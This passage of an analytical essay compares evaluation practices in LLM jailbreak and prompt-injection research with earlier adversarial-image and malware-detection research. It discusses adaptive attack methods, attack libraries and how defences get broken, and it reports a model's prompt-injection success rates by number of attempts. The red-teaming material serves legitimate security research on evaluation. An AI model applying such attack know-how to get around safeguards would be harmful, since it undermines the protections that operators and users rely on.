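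Some of these practical obstacles are shrinking. Ma and colleagues released the program behind AutoDojo in June 2026, along with a library of injections already optimized for various models and defences. The program needs feedback only on whether each attempt succeeded, so researchers can use it without access to a model's internals. The library is even easier to use, but running only its stored injections on a new defence is still a static test, because nobody tuned them to that defence. If practical obstacles were the main reason for weak tests, more defence papers should use the program itself in the next year or two.

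### What conferences and developers ask for

A conference could change the incentives by rejecting security claims that rest only on static tests. None of the calls for papers from four leading security conferences does this. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 comes closest. Authors who submit to its machine learning security track must normally describe the attackers, the parts of the system they can attack, and how general and practical the attack is. The threat model must be plausible, and the evaluation must be linked to it. A reviewer could use that last rule against a paper that describes an adaptive attacker but tests only fixed attacks. But a team that describes an attacker who knows nothing about the defence would satisfy the rule with a static test.

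USENIX asks for the same four elements in its guidance for the 2027 conference. The July 2025 version of its previous call already had a section for machine-learning papers, so this was not a response to the retests. The emphasis on practical attacks also fits the complaint that research attackers are unrealistic better than the complaint that they are too weak. The 2027 calls from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and NDSS, another security conference, have no comparable rule about threat models for machine learning.

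Rules on sharing code could help more. In 2026, ACM CCS and USENIX both required authors to give reviewers their code and data or explain why they could not. This makes it easier for reviewers to check the attacker's default settings, and for others to attack a defence after publication. But the rules allow exceptions for dangerous material, and a team might withhold an effective adaptive attacker on those grounds.

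For 2026, USENIX invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results". Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 conference, lists "No Replication submissions" among its main changes. Researchers can presumably still submit a new attack on old defences as an ordinary paper, but a careful retest that mostly confirms earlier results is now less likely to be accepted there.

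Under USENIX's 2026 ethics guidelines, it is not enough to say that a procedure follows past work, because small differences between two situations can change the conclusion. USENIX applied this rule only to ethics, but the same argument applies to a researcher who reuses the attacker model from an earlier paper.

Conferences do not control what companies publish about their own models, but at least one company has reported how repeated attempts affect its results. Narisetty and colleagues report that Anthropic broke down Claude Opus 4.5's results against adaptive prompt injections in programming tasks by number of attempts. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A reader who saw only the first figure would greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

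Together, the three figures also suggest that some cases are much harder to break than others. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the actual rate after a hundred was 63.0%. Narisetty and colleagues describe the model's chance of failure as climbing "toward certainty under repetition", but a hundred attempts left more than a third of the cases unbroken.

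### Lock-in or a split

Many researchers now accept the criticism of static tests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks one jailbreak defence and proposes another, calls adaptive testing "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims" and includes an adaptive test of its own proposal. Some researchers accept the criticism but still use static tests, in some cases for good reasons.

*Beyond AUROC* (November 2026) uses published prompts and an attacker who does not adapt to test detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. The paper acknowledges that attackers can tune their inputs to evade such detectors, but leaves those attackers out of scope. The researchers wanted to know whether the detectors already missed any known attacks, which a static test can show. They had a reason to reuse this kind of test, so the paper is poor evidence of lock-in, even though a count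 of static tests would include it.

The MLCommons benchmark, whose attacker cannot revise a prompt, also came out a year after the retests. It was designed to compare many models under one set of rules, much as Luo and Han did for attacks. *BrowseSafe++* and the work by Shah and colleagues aim to show what happens when an attacker responds to the system. Static tests survive most clearly where researchers want a ranking, while adaptive tests have caught on in studies of how a system fails against such an attacker.

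A split of this kind fits the record better than strict lock-in. Small teams have changed their tests, and several that kept fixed attacks explained why those attacks suited their question. Cost still matters, but it mostly leads to smaller samples, weaker attackers and goals borrowed from earlier papers. Those compromises could become conventions if later papers copy them without the explanations.

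It is harder to say how quickly the field as a whole is changing, because the papers discussed here are a small and deliberately chosen selection. By comparison, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research last updated in August 2026, catalogues 116 attacks and 63 defences and records how each study was evaluated. Sorting the defences by date and by whether their developers used an adaptive attacker would give a first measure of the change, provided that the sorting also took into account how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker knew.

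## How adversarial-example research changed its tests

LLM researchers have had about a year to respond to the 2025 retests. Researchers who study image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "panda" or "stop sign", went through a similar series of retests between 2016 and 2020, so there is a longer record of how they responded.

### From a curious finding to a threat model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network put it in a category they chose. They found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a network labelled all the altered pictures as ostriches. A network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits after random noise had made them almost unreadable to people, but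 it got every specially altered digit wrong. The researchers called such pictures "adversarial examples" and presented them as a counter-intuitive property of neural networks. They did not describe an attacker or a system that anyone might want to attack.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) fixed the size of the change in advance and calculated roughly the most damaging change of that size. They argued that a classifier should not react to differences too small for a camera or image file to record. For instance, many digital images discard anything below 1/255 of the range from black to white. But their tests on handwritten digits allowed changes of a quarter of that range. This needed a different justification, which was that people can still read the changed digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.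 The method took very little computation and made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the digits.

Researchers who built defences turned this set-up into a threat model. Under the small-perturbation rule, the attacker receives a picture *x* and looks for

*δ*\* = the *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε* for which *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) is largest.

Here *x* is the list of numbers that make up the picture, *y* is its correct category, and *δ* is the list of changes to those numbers. *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. ‖*δ*‖ₚ is the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. The value of *p* determines how size is measured. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number, with *p* = 2 it is straight-line distance, and with *p* = 0 it is the count of altered pixels. A common limit is *ε* = 8/255 with *p* = ∞, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most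 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A defence's score is its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it would still classify correctly after any permitted change. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by running attacks and counting the pictures that are still classified correctly. If the attacks are weak, the estimate is too high.

Researchers often borrowed their measure of perturbation size from one another. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the L0, L2 and L∞ distances because most existing work had picked one of these three. They wrote that none matches human perception perfectly and that they "pass no judgement" on which is best.

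### The search for a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rule in well over fifty recent defence papers. Many of these papers never stated it, so Gilmer and colleagues had to infer it from the experiments. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, but they can usually manage without it. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture.

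Defence papers often mentioned an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who wants a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

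The rule is a poor measure of subtlety too. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change under all of the usual measures. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within the rule. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, its accuracy fell to zero. When they drew random lines across the pictures, one per try, the classifier misread half of the digits within six tries. Its developers had never claimed that it could withstand such changes, so these results don't refute them. But the results do show that a good score under the rule is little evidence of how a classifier will perform against an attacker who doesn't follow it.

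Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, gave the clearest defence of the rule. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he calls it a toy game for basic research. Researchers want to know how a classifier handles pictures outside their collection, but nobody has labelled those pictures, and paying people to do it is slow and expensive. If a change is small enough, the altered picture must belong to the same category as the original, so a computer can mark the answer. On this account, *ε* would ideally be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, so the changes never had to be invisible.

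Goodfellow said the game was not relevant to most practical purposes and compared it to the fruit fly in biology. He had hoped a simple solution to the game would also work on pictures that are harder to score. But the best defences came from training directly for the game, and they failed when the attacker went outside its limits.

This is a good reason to use the rule in a paper about how neural networks behave, but many of the papers in the 2018 survey claimed to improve security. Their authors had adopted the convenient part of the game without the warning about its use. Gilmer and colleagues thought the number of papers showed how much a quantifiable rule helps follow-up research.

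Some researchers also defended the rule on security grounds. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the rule is "highly limited", but argue that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This holds only if the realistic attacker can make such small changes. An attacker can edit every pixel of a picture before uploading it to an online service, but not when the picture comes from a camera pointed at an object.

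Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They reported that most of the relevant attackers could not make small, exact changes to the input and did not have to keep their changes small. The paper presents lessons from experience and gives no counts of attacks, but it supports the complaint of Gilmer and colleagues with evidence from outside the research literature.

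### How the attacks became stronger

Meanwhile, other researchers accepted the rule and asked whether defences met it. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first. It had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped the fast 2014 method. Both results came from attacks that existed before the tests. The following month, Carlini and Wagner published three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. They released their code and asked developers to try these attacks before trusting a new defence.

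In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then tested ten methods of detecting altered pictures, from seven papers, against an attacker who was unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew only how it worked in general. One detector caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's altered digits, but the fully informed attacker got past it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. All ten methods failed against attacks designed for them, and six did much worse than their developers had believed even against the unaware attacker.

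The next retest, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), covered the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change the picture. The classifier's mistakes were still there, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues developed ways to approximate the missing gradients and got past six of the seven completely and the other partly.

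One of the six defences resized each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding colours. In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on altered pictures until it learns to recognise them. The defence's developers reported 80% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so the new encoding had made the classifier weaker.

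The two defences whose claims survived both relied on adversarial training. Their developers had also claimed less than those of the other defences. One team reported only 16% accuracy because it had tested its defence with a strong attack. A reader who compared the published numbers would have ranked that defence near the bottom, even though it had been tested more honestly.

In February 2019, Carlini, Goodfellow and seven other researchers published the guidelines quoted above. One of the others had helped develop the adversarial training that had survived. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to state a threat model and then try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those settings were tuned only against older defences.

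The guidelines also include an unusual attempt to stop a citation chain. The 2017 study of detectors had used the unaware attacker only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak opponent. Later researchers could cite the study as a precedent for testing against that attacker alone. The study's authors write that they regret not making their purpose clear, and they discourage citing the paper to justify such limited testing.

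Researchers could follow the guidelines without testing their defences much harder. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answered the checklist item by item. Under "adaptive attacks" it listed one attack designed for the paper's own model and two standard ones, including the method Carlini and Wagner published in 2016.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same habit in stronger papers. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, including those Carlini described in his retrospective on the field that year. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, yet all thirteen defences failed. A common fault was to inherit an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence and reuse it without changing it to suit the new one.

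Tramèr and colleagues suspected that papers like their own earlier ones were partly to blame, because those papers showed the attack that finally worked but not how the researchers had found it. This time they described their work on each defence from their first reading of its paper, including their initial guesses. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. All but one of the development teams replied when contacted, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for their variety, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences in general would have failed.

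### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) released an automatic test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and they blamed the lack of a reliable test that works without tuning. The most popular attack, for example, takes a series of small steps and may miss many of a classifier's mistakes if the researcher picks the wrong step size.

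Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and adjusts the settings automatically. Three use gradients, and the fourth needs only black-box access. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the reduction was more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

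Later that year, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. The latest version of their paper reports more than 120 evaluations on the leaderboard. They reconciled automatic testing with the warning from Tramèr and colleagues by restricting which classifiers they would test. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run a search of their own before answering, because standard attacks often fail on such designs. The organisers preferred a reliable ranking to one open to all classifiers, though they admit that this may bias the leaderboard.

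A researcher who enters a defence on RobustBench therefore inherits most of the threat model: the four attacks, the images, white-box access and the limit *ε*. The organisers in turn took their limits from "thresholds *ε* established in the literature". Their choice is easier to defend than most inherited threat models, because they explain why changes within those limits should not alter an image's category, and they say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

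The leaderboard's organisers also took precautions against defences that withstand AutoAttack but not other attacks. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, the organisers rerun each test themselves, and anyone may submit an attack tailored to a particular defence. The leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top three entries in the 2020 paper's table, further attacks reduced accuracy by no more than 0.06 percentage points. This is only mildly reassuring, because the developers of those defences had run the extra tests themselves, using AutoAttack and one other general-purpose attack.

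Attack research can become too narrow in the same way. Croce and colleagues observe that researchers had tested new attacks on the same two sets of defended classifiers so often that some of the attacks might work better on those than elsewhere. The leaderboard's larger collection helps with this, but it also limits later work to the classifiers it contains. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), for example, combined AutoAttack's components in new ways and tested the combinations on RobustBench's classifiers.

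AutoAttack became an inherited attacker, but a considerably stronger one than its predecessors. Developers who once chose their own weak attack now face one that had lowered nearly every published score. The remaining risk is that they run only this test, although the people who built it asked them not to.

### What changed and what stayed

The table separates the effort that went into attacking defences from the changes that the attacker was allowed to make.

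| Test | How hard the defence is attacked | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel, 2016 | Two existing attacks | A few pixels, or every pixel slightly |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | An attack designed for each detector | As little as possible, in straight-line distance |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | An attack designed for each defence | Up to the limit in the defence's own paper |
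| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | An attack designed by hand for each defence | Up to the limit in the defence's own paper |
| RobustBench, 2020 | Four automatic attacks, plus any that outsiders submit | Up to a fixed limit taken from earlier papers |

Tramèr and colleagues report that developers had tested almost none of their defences adaptively in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures appear to come from the defences in the successive retests. Those defences were few and chosen in different ways, so the figures are rough, but the rise is large enough that this hardly matters.

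*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) surveyed 20 recent black-box attacks and put 17 of them in groups that typically limit the size of the change to the picture. It classed the other three as "non-traditional", but one of those still limits the number of altered pixels. Only two dropped such limits altogether, by recolouring the picture or covering part of it with a patch.

Papers from 2026 suggest that both halves of this pattern have lasted. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for this kind of robustness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by its small distance from a natural picture, but it is a mathematical study of networks, and Goodfellow recommended the definition for that use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that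 adversarial training still holds up in tests but does not protect against attackers who follow a different rule. It also says the cycle of proposed and broken defences has continued, but its latest example is the 2020 study, so the paper is weak evidence about how developers test defences now.

### Why the tests changed and the rule did not

The order of events helps separate the possible causes of stronger testing. Adaptive tests were already spreading in 2018, before the guidelines, AutoAttack or RobustBench existed. By then, researchers had seen several public refutations, and the attack code was freely available. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also attributes the change to broken defences. The guidelines may explain some of the later increase, and Tramèr and colleagues credit them along with other community efforts.

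Free attack tools had mixed effects on testing. In June 2018, Goodfellow recommended a library of attacks called CleverHans, saying that developers who tested with it could be sure that their model was robust to the best known attacks. Eight months later he co-wrote guidelines that called this kind of testing insufficient. When a tool makes an attack easy to run, users can easily run it badly, and AutoAttack's main improvement was that it had almost no settings for users to choose.

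The history of two leaderboards fits the idea that researchers leave a weak test sooner when somebody makes a better one easy to run. The earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues report that volunteers did so too rarely for the site to give a current picture of the field. RobustBench succeeded with an automatic test that anyone could run, and added volunteers' attacks to it. The two sites differed in other ways too, so ease of testing may not be the only reason RobustBench did better.

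The evidence that reviewers drove the change is weaker. They accepted the seven defences that failed in 2018 and the thirteen that failed in 2020, so they were letting weak tests through. They may have started to ask for adaptive attacks, which would help to explain why nearly all developers included one by 2020, but nobody seems to have counted these requests. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the standard set by Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the attention that weak defences receive. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures to support it.

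Successful attacks on defences could not discredit the small-perturbation rule, because they depended on it. Carlini and colleagues tell attackers to stay within the threat model that a defence's developers state, because an attack outside it does not disprove the developers' claim. This is fair to the developers, but it means that attackers accepted the rule each time they broke a defence. The automatic tests also depend on the rule, because it lets a computer assume that the altered picture still shows the same thing.

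This is closer to lock-in than anything documented so far in LLM research. One of the people who introduced the rule had explained its faults by 2018, but a researcher who drops it loses automatic scoring and comparable results. Lock-in doesn't explain every paper that uses the rule, because some researchers study neural networks with no attacker in mind, and the rule is still a sensible choice for them.

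### Where the comparison with language models fails

LLM researchers have nothing like AutoAttack. In the standard settings Croce and Hein describe, AutoAttack needs no tuning and makes at most about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 black-box queries per image, usually on a fairly small network. GCG needs far more queries to produce a single attack text, on a much larger model, and still often fails. This is partly because a program can change a pixel slightly and check whether that helped, but has to replace a piece of text outright. Skilled people still outperform automated attacks on language models, so a standard suite for these models would give much less assurance than AutoAttack does for images.

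Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models than for altered images. An altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so any other label is wrong. A jailbreak produces text, and its measured success depends heavily on the judge. Some prompt-injection tests avoid this problem by making the attacker's goal a fixed word in the model's output. Like the small-perturbation rule, this makes scoring easier by narrowing what the attacker wants.

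LLM researchers never required a jailbreak to be a small change to somebody else's message, so they avoided the most criticized assumption in research on adversarial images.

Image defences were also easier to retest. The developers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study had released their code or supplied it on request, and RobustBench offers more than 80 classifiers for download. Closed language models, by contrast, can change between tests.

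Image researchers took about three years after the 2017 study of detectors to make adaptive tests routine, even though their attacks took few resources and their results were easy to score. LLM researchers have the advantage of knowing this history, and some took part in it. Even so, a year is a short time for the same change in a field where each test takes more resources.

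## How malware-detection research changed its attacker

Researchers who train classifiers to detect malware (software written to do harm) also borrowed the small-perturbation rule from image research. Unlike most image researchers, some of them later replaced it with a rule that lets the attacker change a program as much as necessary, as long as the altered program still works.

### A limit borrowed from images

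A malware classifier usually reads a list of numbers, called features, that other software has extracted from a program. For example, one feature might be 1 if an app asks to use the camera and 0 if it doesn't. The feature space contains all possible lists of features, and the problem space contains the real objects, here programs. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program, which in turn changes the numbers.

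In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted an image attack to Android apps. They used DREBIN, a dataset of 129,013 apps (5,560 of them malicious) described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. They limited how many features the attacker could change, "as in the computer vision case". They set the limit at 20 because the average malicious app had 62 features, and 20 more would keep it within the usual range.

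Grosse and colleagues recognized that altered malware has to keep working, whereas an altered image has to look the same. They therefore let their attacker only add features, and only in the manifest, a file in which an app lists its components and permissions. An extra line there doesn't interfere with the rest of the app. The attack fooled most of their classifiers on about 60% to 80% of the malicious apps. Although they had replaced the main reason for limiting how much an attacker may change an image, they kept the limit, explaining only that the app should not change too much.

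Two years later, Gilmer and colleagues included malware in their criticism of the rule. They found at least two papers, one by Grosse's team, that proposed defences against attackers who make only a few changes to a feature vector. They thought it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit. Malware authors control the whole program, can rewrite as much of it as they like, and care about a detector's features only when this helps them evade it. Some malware already encrypts its contents differently in each copy.

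Gilmer and colleagues exempted some earlier malware research from this criticism. They also thought an imperfect classifier could still be useful if attackers found its features hard to change.

### A feature vector without a program

A feature-space attack can also produce feature values that no working program would have. Suppose an app secretly tracks a phone's location, and a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in each app and flags any app with a total of 4 or more.

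| Feature | Weight | Original app | Location permission removed | Calendar screen added | Working app with a calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the location | +3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code that reads the location | +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internet access | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calendar screen | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permission to read the calendar | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
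| Flagged? | | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An attacker who may change only one number can get past this detector in two ways, but neither leaves a fully working app. Removing the location permission lowers the total to 3, but Android would then withhold the phone's location, so the app could no longer track anyone. Adding a calendar screen lowers the total to 2, but the screen can't show the user's appointments without permission to read them. A version with both the screen and that permission works, but the detector catches it.

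The one-change limit is also too strict, because a real attacker could keep adding harmless parts until the total fell below 4. The feature-space model therefore allows some changes that no malware author could make and rules out others that any malware author could.

### What a real attack has to satisfy

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on attacks that change real objects. The table compares how these constraints apply to malware and to the image attacks that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016.

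| Constraint | Malware | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code | The attacker can change any pixel |
| Preserved semantics | The program still does what the attacker wants | The change stays within a fixed size |
| Plausibility | The program looks genuine to someone who inspects it | The change stays within a fixed size |
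| Robustness to preprocessing | The changes survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code | Not considered |

Limiting the size of a change is enough to meet two of the constraints for images, but it guarantees neither for malware, because a program can stop working after one small change or keep working after thousands.

Pierazzi and colleagues also gave a name to the calendar permission in the example above. They call it a side-effect feature, meaning one that changes only because the program has to satisfy the constraints. If *x* is the original list of features, *δ* the change the attacker wants and *η* the side effects, the altered program has the features

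*x* + *δ* + *η*.

An attacker usually can't calculate *η* in advance, and it may make the program look either more or less suspicious.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack, which alters the numerical features a detector uses, exists within the limits that real programs impose. The reverse holds if the attacker also knows how to change every feature at will. Attackers can roughly do this with images, because they can set each pixel separately, but they rarely can with software. Treating a feature-space attack as a real one was therefore a reasonable shortcut in image research, but malware researchers adopted it without the condition that justified it.

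To show that real attacks were practical, Pierazzi and colleagues altered working malware from a set of about 170,000 apps. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and could add code but not remove any. The attack succeeded every time against both the detector released with the DREBIN collection and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that forces an attacker to change more features. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter.

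The 100% success rate excludes apps that the editing software failed to alter. The team installed and started the altered apps but couldn't check every function. Still, the attack showed that Sec-SVM's developers had overestimated its strength by counting how many features an attacker had to change. Sec-SVM did force the attacker to change more features, but the resulting apps looked about as ordinary as those that fooled the original detector.

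Pierazzi and colleagues list earlier problem-space attacks on PDF files, Windows programs and Android apps. They mainly gave researchers a way to compare such attacks. Among more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, they counted roughly 40 on malware, or about 2.5%. They wrote that many of the 40 stayed in feature space, but did not say how many.

### Whether realistic attacks make a difference

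A feature-space attacker might still be good enough for training a defence. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* by retraining Android detectors on altered malware. They retrained some on feature vectors altered by two different methods and others on actual modified apps, then measured how many of 100 modified malicious apps each detector caught. Their attacker knew which features a detector used, but not the model itself.

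The table shows five of their ten comparisons. MaMaDroid is a detector that looks at which parts of an app's code call which others.

| Detector | What the real attack altered | Caught without retraining | After retraining on feature vectors | After retraining on the same real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Code | 65% | 69% and 80% | 90% |
| DREBIN | Permission requests | 42% | 53% and 55% | 88% |
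| Neural-network version of DREBIN | Permission requests | 61% | 50% and 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, at random | 0% | 0% and 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, guided by statistics | 0% | 0% and 0% | 96% |

Each test used only 100 apps, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the differences for MaMaDroid are far too large for that. The last column overstates the benefit of realistic retraining, because each detector was tested on the attack used to retrain it. Berger and colleagues therefore also tested each retrained detector against the other real attacks. Retraining DREBIN on one attack usually helped against the rest. But retraining the neural-network version on attacks that altered code made it 5 to 7 points worse at catching altered permission requests, so retraining on one realistic attack can fail to prepare a detector for others.

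*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects classifiers against realistic attacks. It used seven datasets covering text classification, Windows malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and the results depended on the problem. The training gave malware detectors little or no protection but helped text classifiers somewhat. On a set of posts labelled offensive or not, a classifier got 11.6% of realistically altered posts right without special training, 19.2% after training on unrealistic examples and 43.2% after training on realistic ones. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples did not close the gap.

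In botnet detection, training on either realistic or unrealistic examples raised accuracy under attack to 100% on all three datasets, and the unrealistic examples did less harm to ordinary detection. They worked this well even though none of them obeyed the rules of network traffic, such as the rule that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples help when they change the features in roughly the same direction as realistic ones, and by a similar amount. This was true of botnets but not of malware. The botnet result is also a weaker test of realism. The researchers knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors, so their realistic attacker also changed feature vectors, but within the rules of network traffic.

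### Malware from the future

Malware researchers also questioned their test data. Some had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware detectors, which made the problem look almost solved. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that malware detectors' scores had been inflated, partly because researchers often mixed apps from several years before dividing them into training and test sets. A detector could therefore train on malware newer than the malware it was tested on. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and training on one member of a family can be enough for a detector to recognise the others. In real use, a detector can't train on families that have not yet appeared.

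Some researchers also tested on datasets with a far higher share of malware than is found in practice. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates that 6% to 18.8% of Android apps are malicious and settled on 10%, but MaMaDroid's headline score came from a test with 86% malware. When nine apps in ten are malicious, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.95.

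They ran DREBIN and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, with these results:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Years mixed, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Years mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Mixing the years has much the same effect as a static test, because it leaves out an attacker who produces something new after the detector is built. Pendlebury and colleagues, who included their own earlier work in the criticism, wrote that the practice had lasted because many researchers didn't know about the problem, and because those who took time into account could no longer compare their results with others using the usual headline scores. Losing that comparison is the kind of disadvantage that produces lock-in. Pendlebury and colleagues also released software to make the stricter test easier to run.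 An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

Pierazzi and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, adopted its 10% share of malware but deliberately mixed the years instead of following the newer rule. They explained that otherwise they could not have told whether an app evaded the detector because of their attack or because malware had changed.

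*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem, and in 73%, so was training on information that wouldn't be available in practice.

They also showed that unrepresentative data can inflate a detector's measured recall. The DREBIN detector's recall was 96.4% when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when both came from Google Play. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. The DREBIN dataset has a similar bias.

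Berger and colleagues challenged the attacker model inherited from earlier work but still used inherited test data. They took harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from the DREBIN collection, noting that five recent papers had done something similar. This probably matters less for their comparison of retraining methods, since every version of a detector used the same data, but it could have affected how well the detectors did overall.

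### How far the change has gone

Arp and colleagues found an inappropriate threat model at least partly present in more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed. They count a paper under this pitfall if it fails to consider attacks on the learning system at all, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers had kept the feature-space attacker. The papers also cover many subjects besides malware, and the team chose them as representative examples, not at random.

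Nobody seems to have counted how many recent malware papers test altered programs rather than altered feature values. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues come closest with an assessment in *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024). They report a growing number of attacks on real programs but say that researchers have still mostly studied adversarial malware in feature space. They also say that most defences work on features or ignore the constraints on real programs.

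Their own defence protects a component of a commercial antivirus product that examines reports of what a program does when it runs. Their attacker must preserve the program's function but has no strict limit on how much to change. After a few rounds of retraining on feasible changes, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. That result covers only the kinds of change the team allowed, so an attacker who found another kind might still succeed.

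*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) uses both an old and a new attacker to test a Windows malware detector that its operators regularly update as malware changes. One attacker has white-box access and makes small changes to the features. The other has black-box access, sees the detector's scores, and alters real programs without breaking them.

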